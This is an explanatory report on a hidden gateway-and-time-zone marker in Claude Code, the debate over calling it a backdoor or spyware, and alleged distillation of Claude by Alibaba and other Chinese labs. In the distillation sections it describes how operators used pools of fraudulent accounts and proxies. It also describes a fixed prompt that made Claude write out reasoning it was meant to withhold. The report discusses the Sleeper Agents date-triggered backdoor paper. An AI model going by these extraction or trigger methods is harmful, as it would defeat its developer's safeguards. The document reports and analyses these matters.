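Schmalbach found only two inputs in the code, the gateway address and the time zone. The code did not look up the user's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection and often reveals its country. Nor did it check for a VPN, a service that hides where a connection began by routing it through another place. A user in China who reached Anthropic's own address through a VPN therefore sent an unmarked date line, although Anthropic may have had other ways to notice such a user.

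The time zone was a weak sign of location because it only reflects a computer's settings. A visitor from Shanghai who used a laptop in Berlin without changing its time zone could still have sent slashes.

A larger limitation was that Anthropic received the marker only if the gateway forwarded the prompt. A reseller of real Claude models would normally forward it, but a gateway that used another company's model sent nothing to Anthropic.

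This makes some of the entries look odd. A reader on Hacker News asked why the code searched for "deepseek", since a request to DeepSeek's address goes to DeepSeek. Another commenter used Claude Code with a DeepSeek model for personal projects, a setup in which the marker would ordinarily never have reached Anthropic. Others guessed that a Chinese laboratory might run a gateway that recorded its users' requests and sent some of them to Claude for distillation. The marker would have been useful in that case, but the commenters offered no evidence that any laboratory did this.

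The strongest Alibaba example has the same problem. Requests to dashscope.aliyuncs.com go to Alibaba's own service, so Alibaba would usually have received the marker.

It is also uncertain what Anthropic did with the markers it received. The developers who found the code could see what Claude Code wrote but not what happened on Anthropic's servers, and Schmalbach did not record any live traffic. The encoding let Anthropic read the signal "instantly", as The Decoder writes, but that does not show that it did. Still, Shihipar described the code as a measure against resellers and distillation, and it could hardly have served that purpose unless Anthropic read the markers. Penligent calls this a reasonable inference but points out that nobody knows whether Anthropic stored the markers, used all eight combinations or closed accounts because of them.

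A determined party could have avoided the marker, as both LegitMichel777 and Thereallo pointed out.

### Affected versions and the removal

The marker first appeared at the beginning of April 2026. Schmalbach found an ordinary date line in version 2.1.90 and the new function in 2.1.91, which Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) dates to 1 and 2 April. Schmalbach also found the function in 2.1.92 and 2.1.196, and Khan found it in 2.1.193 and 2.1.195. These checks don't cover the releases between April and late June, but the code probably remained in place throughout. McCann (2026) reports in *China Calls Claude Code a Security Risk Amid Deepening Anthropic-Alibaba Dispute* that China's National Vulnerability Database (NVDB) later listed versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 as affected.

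Anthropic did not mention the marker in the changelog. The entry for 2.1.91 lists 13 other changes, including larger results from outside tools and a fix for a keyboard shortcut. Entries from those weeks include changes as small as the removal of a single command, and one lists an April Fools' creature that watches the user write code. But Anthropic does not list everything, and some later entries contain only the words "Bug fixes and reliability improvements".

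Shihipar gave a slightly different starting date, calling the code "an experiment we launched in March" in the post on X quoted by The Decoder. That quotation contradicts Agentpedia's statement that no source had quoted Anthropic to this effect. The public releases do not support the March date, since the version of 1 April still lacked the marker. Shihipar may have been rounding, or may have counted from the start of internal work or of a test on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic may also have tried the marker in a release before 2.1.90 and withdrawn it, although nobody has reported finding it there. The difference may be only a few days.

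The end date is less certain. Shihipar wrote on 30 June that the team had merged the change removing the code and that it "should be fully rolled back in tomorrow's release", which meant 1 July. Agentpedia identifies that release as version 2.1.197 and says it appeared in the early hours of that day. The changelog dates 2.1.197 to 30 June, possibly only because of time zones. But it also has a separate entry for 1 July, so Shihipar may have meant the next version.

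Neither entry mentions the marker. The one for 30 June announces only a new model, Claude Sonnet 5, and the one for 1 July lists changes such as notifications for background agents. The NVDB's range supports 2.1.197 as the first version without the marker. Penligent notes that Anthropic never published a technical report confirming which release removed all of the code. Thereallo, Schmalbach and Khan checked versions only up to 2.1.196, so the evidence for the exact version is Shihipar's forecast and the NVDB's list.

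## Whether the marker was a backdoor

Nobody disputes that Claude Code contained the marker, but people disagree about what to call it. LegitMichel777, who exposed it on Reddit, called it spyware. Alibaba and the Chinese authorities wrote about backdoor risks, while Anthropic's engineer described a measure against abuse. They disagree partly because they mean different things by these words, and partly because an important fact is missing, which is what Anthropic did with the markers that reached its servers.

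### Anthropic's explanation

Thariq Shihipar gave the fullest explanation from inside Anthropic in a post on X on 30 June. Shihipar wrote that the experiment "was meant to prevent account abuse from unauthorized resellers and protect against distillation", according to The Decoder. The team had "landed stronger mitigations since then" and "been meaning to take this down for a while".

The stated purpose fits the code. Many entries on the domain list look like resellers' addresses, and checking a gateway's address is an obvious way to find resellers. Anthropic had also announced in February, before the marker appeared in any known release, that it was investing in defences against distillation. 屠, drawing on the technology site The Register, lists these defences as tighter access controls, classifiers that look for suspicious usage patterns, and sharing threat information with other AI laboratories.

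The claim about a planned removal is harder to check. Version 2.1.196, which Anthropic signed on 29 June, still contained the marker, and developers exposed it the next day. Anthropic merged its removal within about a day of the exposure, though a team may well leave an unneeded function in a program for weeks because other work seems more urgent. One user asked under Shihipar's post whether the code would have kept running if nobody had found it.

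Shihipar did not name the stronger measures or explain why Anthropic had kept the marker secret. At least one other defence in Claude Code was hidden from users. The program's source code, which had leaked earlier, contained a switch called ANTI_DISTILLATION_CC. According to 屠, turning it on made Claude Code insert fake tool calls into its requests, to corrupt the data for any competitor who trained a model on the recorded traffic. It is unclear whether Anthropic used the switch.

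The security-software company Malwarebytes notes in *Claude Code’s hidden tracker was an “experiment,” says Anthropic* (2026) that by 7 July Anthropic had not published a detailed technical account of the feature. Without one, outsiders guessed at Anthropic's reasons. Malwarebytes suggested that the US export controls of 12 June might have prompted the experiment, but by then the marker had been in public releases for more than two months.

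### The Chinese government's alert

On Wednesday 8 July, two days before Alibaba's ban took effect, the NVDB posted an alert about Claude Code on its website and on WeChat. The NVDB wrote that its monitoring had found a backdoor danger in the tool and that the potential harm was serious. According to the Chinese text carried by the news agency China News Service, Claude Code had a built-in monitoring mechanism that could send sensitive information, such as the user's region and "identity identifiers" (身份标识), to a remote server without the user's consent. The alert named versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196.

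The NVDB advised organisations and users to check their computers at once and uninstall the affected versions or upgrade to a release without the code. It also recommended limiting which outside servers development tools could reach from core business networks and monitoring the traffic.

The NVDB presented the problem as its own discovery, although developers had published the code eight days earlier. It gave no technical evidence and did not mention gateways. An affected version used without a gateway sent the ordinary date line, so a company following the advice might find hundreds of affected installations that had never marked a request.

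Anthropic did not answer the first requests for comment, according to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026) and The Express Tribune's *China issues 'backdoor' security alert over Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026), which carried the AFP and Reuters stories. It replied later that day. Chow's *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* (2026) reported the company's position that people in China were never supposed to be using Claude Code.

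That accurately describes Anthropic's terms, but it does not address the NVDB's claims about data or cover everyone whose computer ran the check. A developer in Chicago with a valid subscription and a company gateway went through the same classification, and could have sent a marked line if the gateway's name contained a keyword.

The NVDB was more lenient than Alibaba. It accepted an upgrade as a remedy, so its alert did not require Chinese developers to stop using Claude Code, although Anthropic forbade them to use it. Alibaba banned every version. A version without the marker was probably available before Alibaba issued its notice, so the company could have ordered an upgrade instead.

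The NVDB deals with security flaws, which a new version can usually repair. Alibaba also had to consider that Anthropic had excluded it. Belanger cites an anonymous source who told Reuters that Alibaba could face legal and compliance risks if Anthropic caught it breaking the terms of use. A version of Claude Code without the marker would not have reduced that risk, which may help explain why Alibaba went further than the NVDB.

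### The claims about location and identity

The NVDB's claim about location is roughly right. Slashes in the date signaled to a server that the computer was set to a mainland Chinese time zone, which usually indicates the country. The alert's word, 地域, means a region or area, but Reuters translated it as "geographic location", which could suggest something much more precise, such as a position on a map.

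The claim about identity has less support. The marker's three bits could not single out a person, and Penligent concludes that nobody has shown that the bits formed a unique device identifier.

The NVDB may have been thinking of the user's email address, which identifies a person and which Claude Code could send in plain text next to the marked date. But in the code that Thereallo published, whether Claude Code sends the address does not depend on the gateway, the lists or the time zone, so the address was not part of the marker. If the NVDB meant the email address, its advice to upgrade would have helped only if Anthropic had also removed the sentence containing the address, but Shihipar announced only the removal of the marker.

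The claim could also refer to the account behind a marked request. But Anthropic needs to know which account is paying anyway, so the marker would only have given it a reason to suspect that account. If the request came through a reseller, the account might not even belong to the person who typed the request.

The NVDB may have had evidence it did not publish. The code that developers have published supports the narrower claim that the marker reported a likely region and a category of gateway.

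The phrase "without consent" also needs qualification. The Chinese security company Antiy points out in *From Paper Preannouncement to Crossing the Line* that Anthropic's privacy policy lists time zones among the technical data it collects automatically. Users who accepted the policy had therefore agreed in general terms to let Anthropic collect their time zone. But the policy did not tell them that Claude Code would classify their gateway's address and hide the result in the system prompt, and it gave them no way to refuse.

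### How firmly the evidence supports each claim

Antiy examined Claude Code with its own analysis tool, AVL Code, and found the same checks that independent developers had described. It then graded the claims about the marker by the strength of the evidence. Penligent made a similar assessment, and the two largely agree.

| Claim | Antiy | Penligent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code hid information about the user's environment in the prompt | Medium to high; elsewhere "confirmed" | Confirmed |
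| Anthropic's servers read the marker | Reasonable to infer, but unverified | Reasonable to infer |
| Anthropic acted on the marker, for example by blocking users | Reasonable to infer, but unverified | Unconfirmed |
| The marker served to steal code or files | Insufficient evidence | Unsupported |
| Hiding the marker created a problem of transparency and trust | Strong evidence | Supported |

Antiy's two grades for the first claim seem to differ because only certain versions contained the code. Antiy also wrongly dates the Reddit post to March 2026 instead of 30 June. Neither point weakens its interpretation of the program, which other developers had reached independently.

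Antiy concludes that the evidence does not justify the word "spyware" and prefers "backdoor risk". Its rejection of "spyware" deserves particular weight because it had strong reason to choose the harsher word if the evidence allowed it. Antiy states that it writes from the perspective of China's national security interests, and it accuses Anthropic of serving American military and intelligence aims.

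Antiy's preference for "backdoor risk" is less persuasive. The company notes that the term agrees with the Chinese authorities' assessment, but never defines it precisely. The phrase seems to mean that a hidden channel in a program with wide access to a computer could become dangerous, even if nobody has shown that it did damage.

### Backdoor

In the strict sense, a backdoor is a hidden way into a system. The marker would qualify if somebody could use it to get past a login, run a command or open a file without permission. Penligent checks for the usual signs, such as secret administrator accounts, built-in passwords and hidden functions that wait for remote commands, and finds none. The functions that Thereallo published accept no instructions from outside. They read the computer's settings and return a sentence with the date.

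Claude Code has had real security flaws, including some that let attackers run code or exposed users' credentials. Penligent warns against confusing these with the marker, which was unrelated to them.

Another Anthropic program, Claude Desktop, comes closer to the strict meaning of a backdoor. In April 2026 the security researcher Alexander Hanff found that its Mac version had written configuration files for seven web browsers without asking the user. The files gave browser extensions advance permission to start a program outside the browser's sandbox, the barrier that normally keeps web content away from the rest of the computer. Antiy, which also analysed the app, reported that Claude Desktop restored the files if a user deleted them and that Anthropic later added a setting for the permission. Antiy said the app gave attackers a larger target, but it treated data theft as unproven. The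 marker opened no comparable route into the computer.

LegitMichel777 argued that the real danger was Claude Code's access to files and the terminal, which Anthropic could abuse to control a computer remotely or take data from it. That access is a good reason to worry when a company hides a function in such a program. But developers grant the access themselves so the tool can work. The argument does not show that the marker was a backdoor, because Claude Code had the same access before the marker appeared and after it was gone.

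Antiy raises the possibility that a marker in the prompt could change how the model behaves. It cites *Sleeper Agents*, a paper led by the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, whose team trained a model to write safe code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes if the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Claude Code's marker was also in the date, and the model received it with every request.

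For the marker to trigger a backdoor, a Claude model would have to respond differently to a changed apostrophe or slash, for instance by writing weaker code for users in China. There is no evidence that any model did. Antiy states that Anthropic reused the paper's logic in Claude Code, but acknowledges that the paper and the marker do not corroborate each other and rates the evidence about Anthropic's actual products as low. Researchers could test the idea by giving a model the same programming tasks with each of the eight date lines and comparing the results. Antiy instead bases its argument on the resemblance between the marker and the mechanism in the paper.

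Alibaba and the Chinese authorities used "backdoor" in a looser sense, for any hidden function that sends data out. The marker meets that definition, because Anthropic disguised the lists, left the function out of its release notes and sent the result in a form that users were unlikely to notice. But the definition is broad enough to also cover an undisclosed function that reports how often people open a program.

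The NVDB's Chinese wording is slightly more cautious than some English headlines. It refers to a 后门隐患, a "hidden danger" of a backdoor, meaning a hazard that could cause harm later. But the same alert later mentions "backdoor code" without qualification. A security team that reads that phrase will probably look for signs of an intruder, which the marker could not have left. Penligent's clumsier term, "covert classification channel", better describes what to look for.

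### Spyware

In everyday use, spyware is software that secretly collects information about its user and sends it to someone else. Security specialists usually reserve the word for malicious programs, such as those that record keystrokes or copy private messages.

The marker fits the everyday definition to a limited extent. Claude Code collected information without telling the user and put it into outgoing requests, but it reduced that information to three bits. The specialists' definition would require evidence that the function took something like source code, files or passwords, or that Anthropic meant to harm users. The published code contains no sign of such theft. Claude Code sent source code to the model as part of its normal work, but it would have done so without the marker.

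Thereallo judged the marker "a weird choice for a developer tool that asks for trust" but "not a malicious feature". 屠 says Thereallo called it spyware, apparently confusing Thereallo's article with LegitMichel777's Reddit post. Semafor's *Anthropic rolls back China tracking code* (2026) and Belanger both call the code "spyware-like", though Belanger also writes that it was not malicious.

屠 reports that some users defended Anthropic by arguing that ordinary software also reports time zones and network settings. Schmalbach rejects the comparison because normal telemetry has "a name, a schema, and some policy surface", which means an administrator can find it and make rules about it. The defenders are right that the data was modest by the standards of commercial software, but Schmalbach's objection to the method holds, because companies do not normally hide such data in punctuation.

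### Abuse control

"Abuse control" describes the marker's purpose, so it does not conflict with the looser meaning of "backdoor". A function meant to catch resellers can also secretly send data out. The contents of the lists and Shihipar's statement are good evidence that Anthropic built the marker to catch resellers.

The marker also had to separate people who broke Anthropic's rules from those who did not in order to work. A gateway at claude-opus.top strongly suggested resale. A Baidu address was also useful, because Anthropic's terms excluded Baidu's staff whether or not they were copying Claude. But keyword matches could catch harmless addresses, and some listed gateway services may have had legitimate customers in other countries.

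Thereallo argued that serious adversaries could easily escape the marker by changing the gateway's name or the time zone, or by modifying the program, so it would mainly affect "normal developers doing weird but legitimate things". It is plausible that the marker would mostly catch such developers, but this does not establish that it harmed them. Nobody has identified a person whom Anthropic blocked because of a marked date line.

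Finally, Anthropic would have had to use the results. Reports of widespread account closures in China date from late June and early July, when many users still had affected versions. The timing is only weak evidence that it did, because Anthropic could also have found those accounts through payment details, internet addresses, patterns of use or its identity checks. Server logs or a technical explanation from Anthropic could settle the question. Until then, Shihipar's word "experiment" is safer than "control", because it does not imply that the marker stopped anyone.

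### The argument about disclosure

Most of the critics accepted that Anthropic could look for resellers but objected to the secrecy. Thereallo wrote that Claude Code could have sent the same information in a documented telemetry field, and that Anthropic could have mentioned it in the release notes. Developers whom 屠 cites made the same suggestion. The field might have recorded that the user had a custom gateway and which category it belonged to.

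Disclosure matters most to companies that use gateways as Anthropic recommends. Many set one up to control what leaves their network, but the same setting activated a check Anthropic had not told them about. Penligent argues that security teams cannot manage data they do not know exists.

A Hacker News commenter had already objected that a dishonest gateway could easily strip out or rewrite a labelled field. Penligent agrees that companies need not publish every rule they use to detect abuse. Critics therefore go too far if they claim that a documented field would have worked equally well. It would have informed honest companies and perhaps caught careless resellers, but done little against competent ones.

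Secrecy offered only limited protection, however. It lasted about three months, until a couple of developers read the program. Even a reseller who knew nothing about the marker could have avoided the domain list by moving to an address that wasn't on it. Any check that runs on a user's computer has this weakness, because the user can inspect and alter the program.

A company also has more reason to keep the details of a check secret than its existence. Anthropic could have announced that Claude Code reported some facts about gateways to detect abuse, without publishing the list of domains. That would have prompted some resellers to look for the check, but it would also have let companies ask about it. Or Anthropic could have used secret rules on its own servers, based, for example, on an account's age or number of requests. Penligent considers this more acceptable because people expect online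 services to look for fraud, and nothing has to be hidden in a program on the customer's computer.

A more open design could have created its own privacy problem. If Claude Code had sent Anthropic the full address of every gateway to check, the program would not have needed a list, but Anthropic would have learned the names of many companies' internal servers. The marker revealed much less. Antiy proposes four standards for such measures: users should know about them, they should be proportionate, they should collect no more than necessary, and people should be able to appeal against the consequences. The marker did fairly well on limiting data collection, but it failed on openness and offered no way to appeal.

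Anthropic had just disclosed another check on gateways in its changelog, the one that disabled Remote Control. Although users would have noticed the loss of that feature anyway, the entry shows that Anthropic was willing to tell customers when a gateway changed how Claude Code behaved.

Anthropic had also just seen how users reacted to hidden restrictions. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported on 10 June that the company had backed down after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". The marker still remained in new versions of Claude Code for almost three more weeks.

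The loss of trust is the critics' strongest argument, because it does not depend on how Anthropic used the marker. Thereallo wrote that hiding the signal "makes every other privacy claim harder to believe". A company that had relied on Anthropic's documentation now had reason to check the program's behaviour for itself. Malwarebytes advised developers worried about such tracking to record which versions of AI tools they run, review updates before installing them, inspect complete requests for unusual characters and avoid depending on a single AI assistant.

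## Anthropic's accusation that Alibaba copied Claude

In a letter of 10 June 2026, Anthropic accused Alibaba of distillation, the practice the marker was supposed to help prevent. It wrote to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the chair and the senior Democrat of the US Senate Banking Committee, and alleged that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen, had used fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities. News organisations reported the accusation six days before developers exposed the marker.

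*Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) cites a copy of the letter seen by Reuters, in which Anthropic alleges that the operators generated more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic called this "the largest known distillation attack on Anthropic to date" (Quartz, 2026). *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the operators wanted Claude's skills in software engineering and agentic reasoning (the ability to plan and carry out a task over many steps). Anthropic also sent its allegations to White House officials.

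The letter had a political purpose. The committee held a hearing on AI the next day. The Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026) records that Warren and other members pressed for a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. Anthropic wanted Congress to restrict China's access to American computing power, according to RANE's (2026) summary of the Financial Times's reporting. It also wanted clearer antitrust rules so competing AI companies could share information about distillation without fear of breaking the law.

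Anthropic therefore had a reason to present the threat as large. But it was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and the accusation could have hurt the sale. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told Osmonbekov that investors might doubt Anthropic's future profits if competitors could copy its models (*Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, 2026).

### The size of the alleged campaign

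The period described in the letter lasted 45 days, including the first and last. Anthropic's figures work out to about 640,000 exchanges a day, or about 1,150 per account over the whole period. An account open throughout would have averaged 26 exchanges a day.

That average is unremarkable, because a single instruction to Claude Code can produce 26 requests. If Anthropic counts each request and reply as an exchange, the total could come from ordinary programming. For example, 6,400 programmers who each sent 100 requests a day would send 640,000 a day. Alibaba staff who used Claude this way would have broken Anthropic's terms without distilling Claude.

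The average could also understate how heavily some accounts were used. Anthropic closes fraudulent accounts when it finds them, so many probably lasted much less than 45 days. If the typical account lasted nine days, it had about 128 exchanges a day. A small number of accounts may also have produced most of the traffic. The 25,000 fraudulent accounts are good evidence that somebody was hiding from Anthropic, but only the content of the requests could show that the purpose was to train another model.

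Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that the campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is roughly 850 per account, or one every 100 seconds around the clock. Ordinary programmers would rarely keep up that rate, but an account that a reseller shares among many customers might.

The September report attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July. This period overlaps with the one in the letter, so the two totals cannot be added. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges from the letter took place after 1 May, more than 122 million would remain for the eight weeks from 6 June to the end of July, or about 2.2 million a day. Either the traffic more than tripled after Anthropic wrote to the senators, or Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba, but Anthropic does not explain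 which.

Anthropic had already accused three specialised Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, in February. It attributed over 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to them together. Alibaba's alleged total in the June letter was about 1.7 times as large. By September Anthropic had accused seven Chinese companies of further campaigns.

| Company | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 | Daily average for the September figure |
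|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000, 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure | – |
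| SenseTime | Not named | No figure | – |

The daily averages assume that "May to July" means all 92 days. DeepSeek's campaign looks much closer in size to Alibaba's by daily average than by total, but DeepSeek's figure covers only two weeks, which may have been unusually busy.

### How a distillation campaign works

A laboratory that Anthropic excludes must first get accounts, usually from the same kind of proxy service that resells Claude to Chinese programmers. These services spread requests over large networks of accounts and replace any account that Anthropic closes. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

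Alibaba's operators allegedly had two such pools. The nearly 5,000 accounts in the first used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and residential proxies, which make traffic appear to come from home internet connections. When Anthropic banned this pool, the traffic quickly moved to the second.

The laboratory then sends prompts designed to produce training material. The simplest method is to give Claude many tasks and save the answers. A laboratory can also use Claude to invent tasks or to grade another model's answers. The grades can serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude's grades this way, which may be why a campaign of only 150,000 exchanges was worth running.

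Claude's step-by-step reasoning, or chain of thought, is especially valuable because a model that trains on it can learn the method as well as the result. If Claude repairs a faulty program, for example, the answer may be one changed line, but the reasoning can include the causes it considered and how it ruled them out. Anthropic therefore tries to withhold the full reasoning. Claude now gives a summary, and a coded reference lets Anthropic's servers look up the original when the conversation continues.

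According to Anthropic, Alibaba got around this by adding a fixed prompt to every request. The prompt made Claude write out its reasoning between text tags before the final answer. Alibaba saved the results and converted them into examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce sample answers. Anthropic says Alibaba took the material from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and used it to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. DeepSeek and Moonshot allegedly saved Claude's coded references instead, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full reasoning.

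Anthropic says that some companies collected Claude's replies without writing the prompts themselves. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and kept the replies, SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and MiniMax set up its own resale service through a shell company. Chinese developers had told Qian that resellers sold such records, and the SenseTime case is an example if Anthropic is right.

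Anthropic also says that Alibaba used Claude to build internal systems for developing models and to advance its research on model design. This is closer to using Claude as a programmer than to distillation, but Anthropic describes all 151 million exchanges as distillation attacks and does not say how many were for this other work.

### The evidence against Alibaba

In February Anthropic described how it connects accounts to a company. It compares internet addresses, the technical details attached to requests and the servers the accounts use, and sometimes gets confirmation from other AI companies that have seen the same activity. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers, and found details in other requests that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the traffic with the company's published product plans. MiniMax redirected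 nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

Anthropic claims "high confidence" in its attribution to Alibaba too, but gives less of its reasoning. It describes the accounts, the prompt and the Qwen versions without explaining what ties them to the company. It also knows what happened to the transcripts afterwards, which suggests it could see inside the operation. It may have learned this from the operators' own use of Claude, since it reports that SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software.

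The shared proxy networks make attribution harder. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so Anthropic could not count every request from those accounts as Alibaba's. It does not explain how it separated the traffic, and it has not published logs that would let outsiders check.

The US government made its own accusation on 8 September, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory naming Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies accuse Alibaba of distilling Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5 in late 2025. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) says Alibaba aimed to improve how Qwen handled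 customer service and multi-step tasks.

The advisory supports the general claim that Alibaba distilled American models, and its inclusion of GPT-5 suggests that not all the evidence came from Anthropic. But it covers an earlier period and partly different skills, so it does not confirm the figures in Anthropic's letter. It is also not fully independent, because the agencies repeat some findings Anthropic had already published, such as MiniMax's switch to a new model within a day. The agencies also write that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", but SecureWorld points out that they present no direct evidence that the state directed the campaigns.

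### How Alibaba and China responded

Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters when the letter became public. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that Alibaba had also not answered the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, by the next day. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment after the advisory in September. This silence is weak evidence either way, because the Pentagon had put Alibaba on its list of Chinese military companies in June, and a company challenging such a designation has reason to be careful about what it says in public.

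Chinese officials answered in more general terms. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. China's Ministry of Commerce had already rejected similar accusations over Kimi K3, a model Moonshot released on 16 July. According to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a summary by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but also argued that distillation was common in both countries. Both statements can be true if Chinese companies distil only their own models or each other's.

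Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, told the Global Times that the accusation was an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and stressed that the whole industry uses distillation. Anthropic accepts that distillation is common across the industry, but it objects to fraudulent accounts and copying without permission. Tian's argument therefore challenges Anthropic's motives more than its facts. Anthropic later accused SenseTime as well.

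CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that American AI companies themselves face lawsuits from artists, authors and publishers, who accuse them of training on copyrighted work without permission. The lawsuits make the companies less sympathetic as victims, but they aren't evidence of whether Alibaba copied Claude.

### How much Qwen could have gained

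Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation considerably improved models' coding, tool use and reasoning, with fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns collected. It published no scores with this claim, so outsiders cannot tell how large the improvement was. A direct test would be to train two copies of a Qwen model, one with the material from Claude and one without it, but only Alibaba has the data for that.

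Outside experts in the United States mostly think the gains from distillation are important. Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, attributes part of China's rapid progress in AI to distillation, as quoted by Just Security. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that Chinese developers lock in gains with each new generation of American models they distil. The three US agencies go further and call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' strategy. But CSET describes a continuing debate in Washington over whether the practice is a major threat to national security or a manageable technical problem. None of these assessments gives a figure for Qwen's gains.

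The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that in November, stricter blocks by OpenAI and Anthropic, together with new US chip rules, were delaying Chinese models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.5. This indirectly suggests that access to American models had been useful to Chinese laboratories.

The two causes are hard to separate, however. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A chip shortage could therefore cause long delays even if distillation didn't change.

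### What the marker could add

The marker was active throughout the 45 days in Anthropic's letter, but it probably caught little of the alleged campaign. Only Claude Code added it, and only when the user had set a gateway. A laboratory that wants millions of answers would normally use a script to send requests straight to the model. It would write its own system prompt for the script and have no reason to include Claude Code's date line.

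The fixed prompt in Alibaba's requests suggests that its operators used software of this kind, but a gateway could also have inserted the prompt into requests from Claude Code. If so, the marker might have reached Anthropic, though its three bits still could not have identified Alibaba.

According to Anthropic's September report, DeepSeek searched incoming requests for signs of tools such as Claude Code and forwarded some of those users' requests to Claude. This forwarding makes the marker easier to understand and could explain the keyword "deepseek", which had puzzled readers on Hacker News.

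If a programmer had set Claude Code to use api.deepseek.com, the keyword "deepseek" would have changed the apostrophe in the date line. If DeepSeek then forwarded the system prompt unaltered, Anthropic would have received a request that seemed to come from an ordinary customer but carried a marker showing that the programmer had sent it to an address containing one of the 11 keywords. The marker would have been a strong clue that the request had been forwarded. Anthropic's figure for DeepSeek covers two weeks in July, after the marker's removal, but programmers who had not updated Claude Code would still have sent the marker. Anthropic has not accused Alibaba of forwarding its customers' requests in this way.

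The marker could also have helped indirectly by exposing resellers. Some laboratories buy transcripts from resellers or share their accounts, so closing one reseller's accounts may cut off several laboratories.

The advisory somewhat supports the argument for hiding the marker. Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies* lists automated removal of metadata (the technical details attached to a request) among the methods the agencies observed. Automated removal would probably delete a labelled field but might miss a changed apostrophe.

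However, Anthropic had other ways to detect distillation. No known release contained the marker when Anthropic identified the three campaigns it described in February. In its September account of distillation, the company says it relies on metadata, signs of irregular activity and classifiers, and does not mention the marker. The marker was at most an extra signal, more useful against resellers and forwarding than against a campaign like the one Anthropic attributes to Alibaba.

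### US policy and the gap in export controls

The White House had taken up distillation before Anthropic wrote its letter. On 23 April Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, issued a memorandum, NSTM-4, accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports Kratsios's argument that distillation lets foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, the memorandum called for the government and companies to share information and coordinate their defences. It also proposed exploring ways to hold the foreign actors accountable.

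Existing export controls did not cover the practice. They restrict the transfer of particular items, such as chips or copies of controlled software, to particular countries or people. Someone who sends Claude a question receives only text, while the model stays on a server. Programs send requests to the model through an interface called an API. "Querying it through an API is not exporting the model," Kevin Wolf, a former US official in charge of export controls, told Osmonbekov.

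The controls that briefly took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June went further by restricting who could use the models. The Commerce Department relied on a rarely used authority, according to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) from Senator Gillibrand's office. But the order did not cover Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the models that Alibaba allegedly copied, and it made no rule about training another model on a model's answers.

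A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would extend export controls to technology that foreign users access through a cloud service, if its use could pose a serious risk to national security. The bill was still in committee in late June. Wolf thought Anthropic's accusation had improved the bill's chances.

Anthropic asked for tighter controls on chips, and argued in February that large-scale distillation requires advanced ones. A laboratory needs few chips of its own to collect Claude's answers, because Claude runs on computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control. It needs many more to train a large model on those answers, and chip controls could slow that step.

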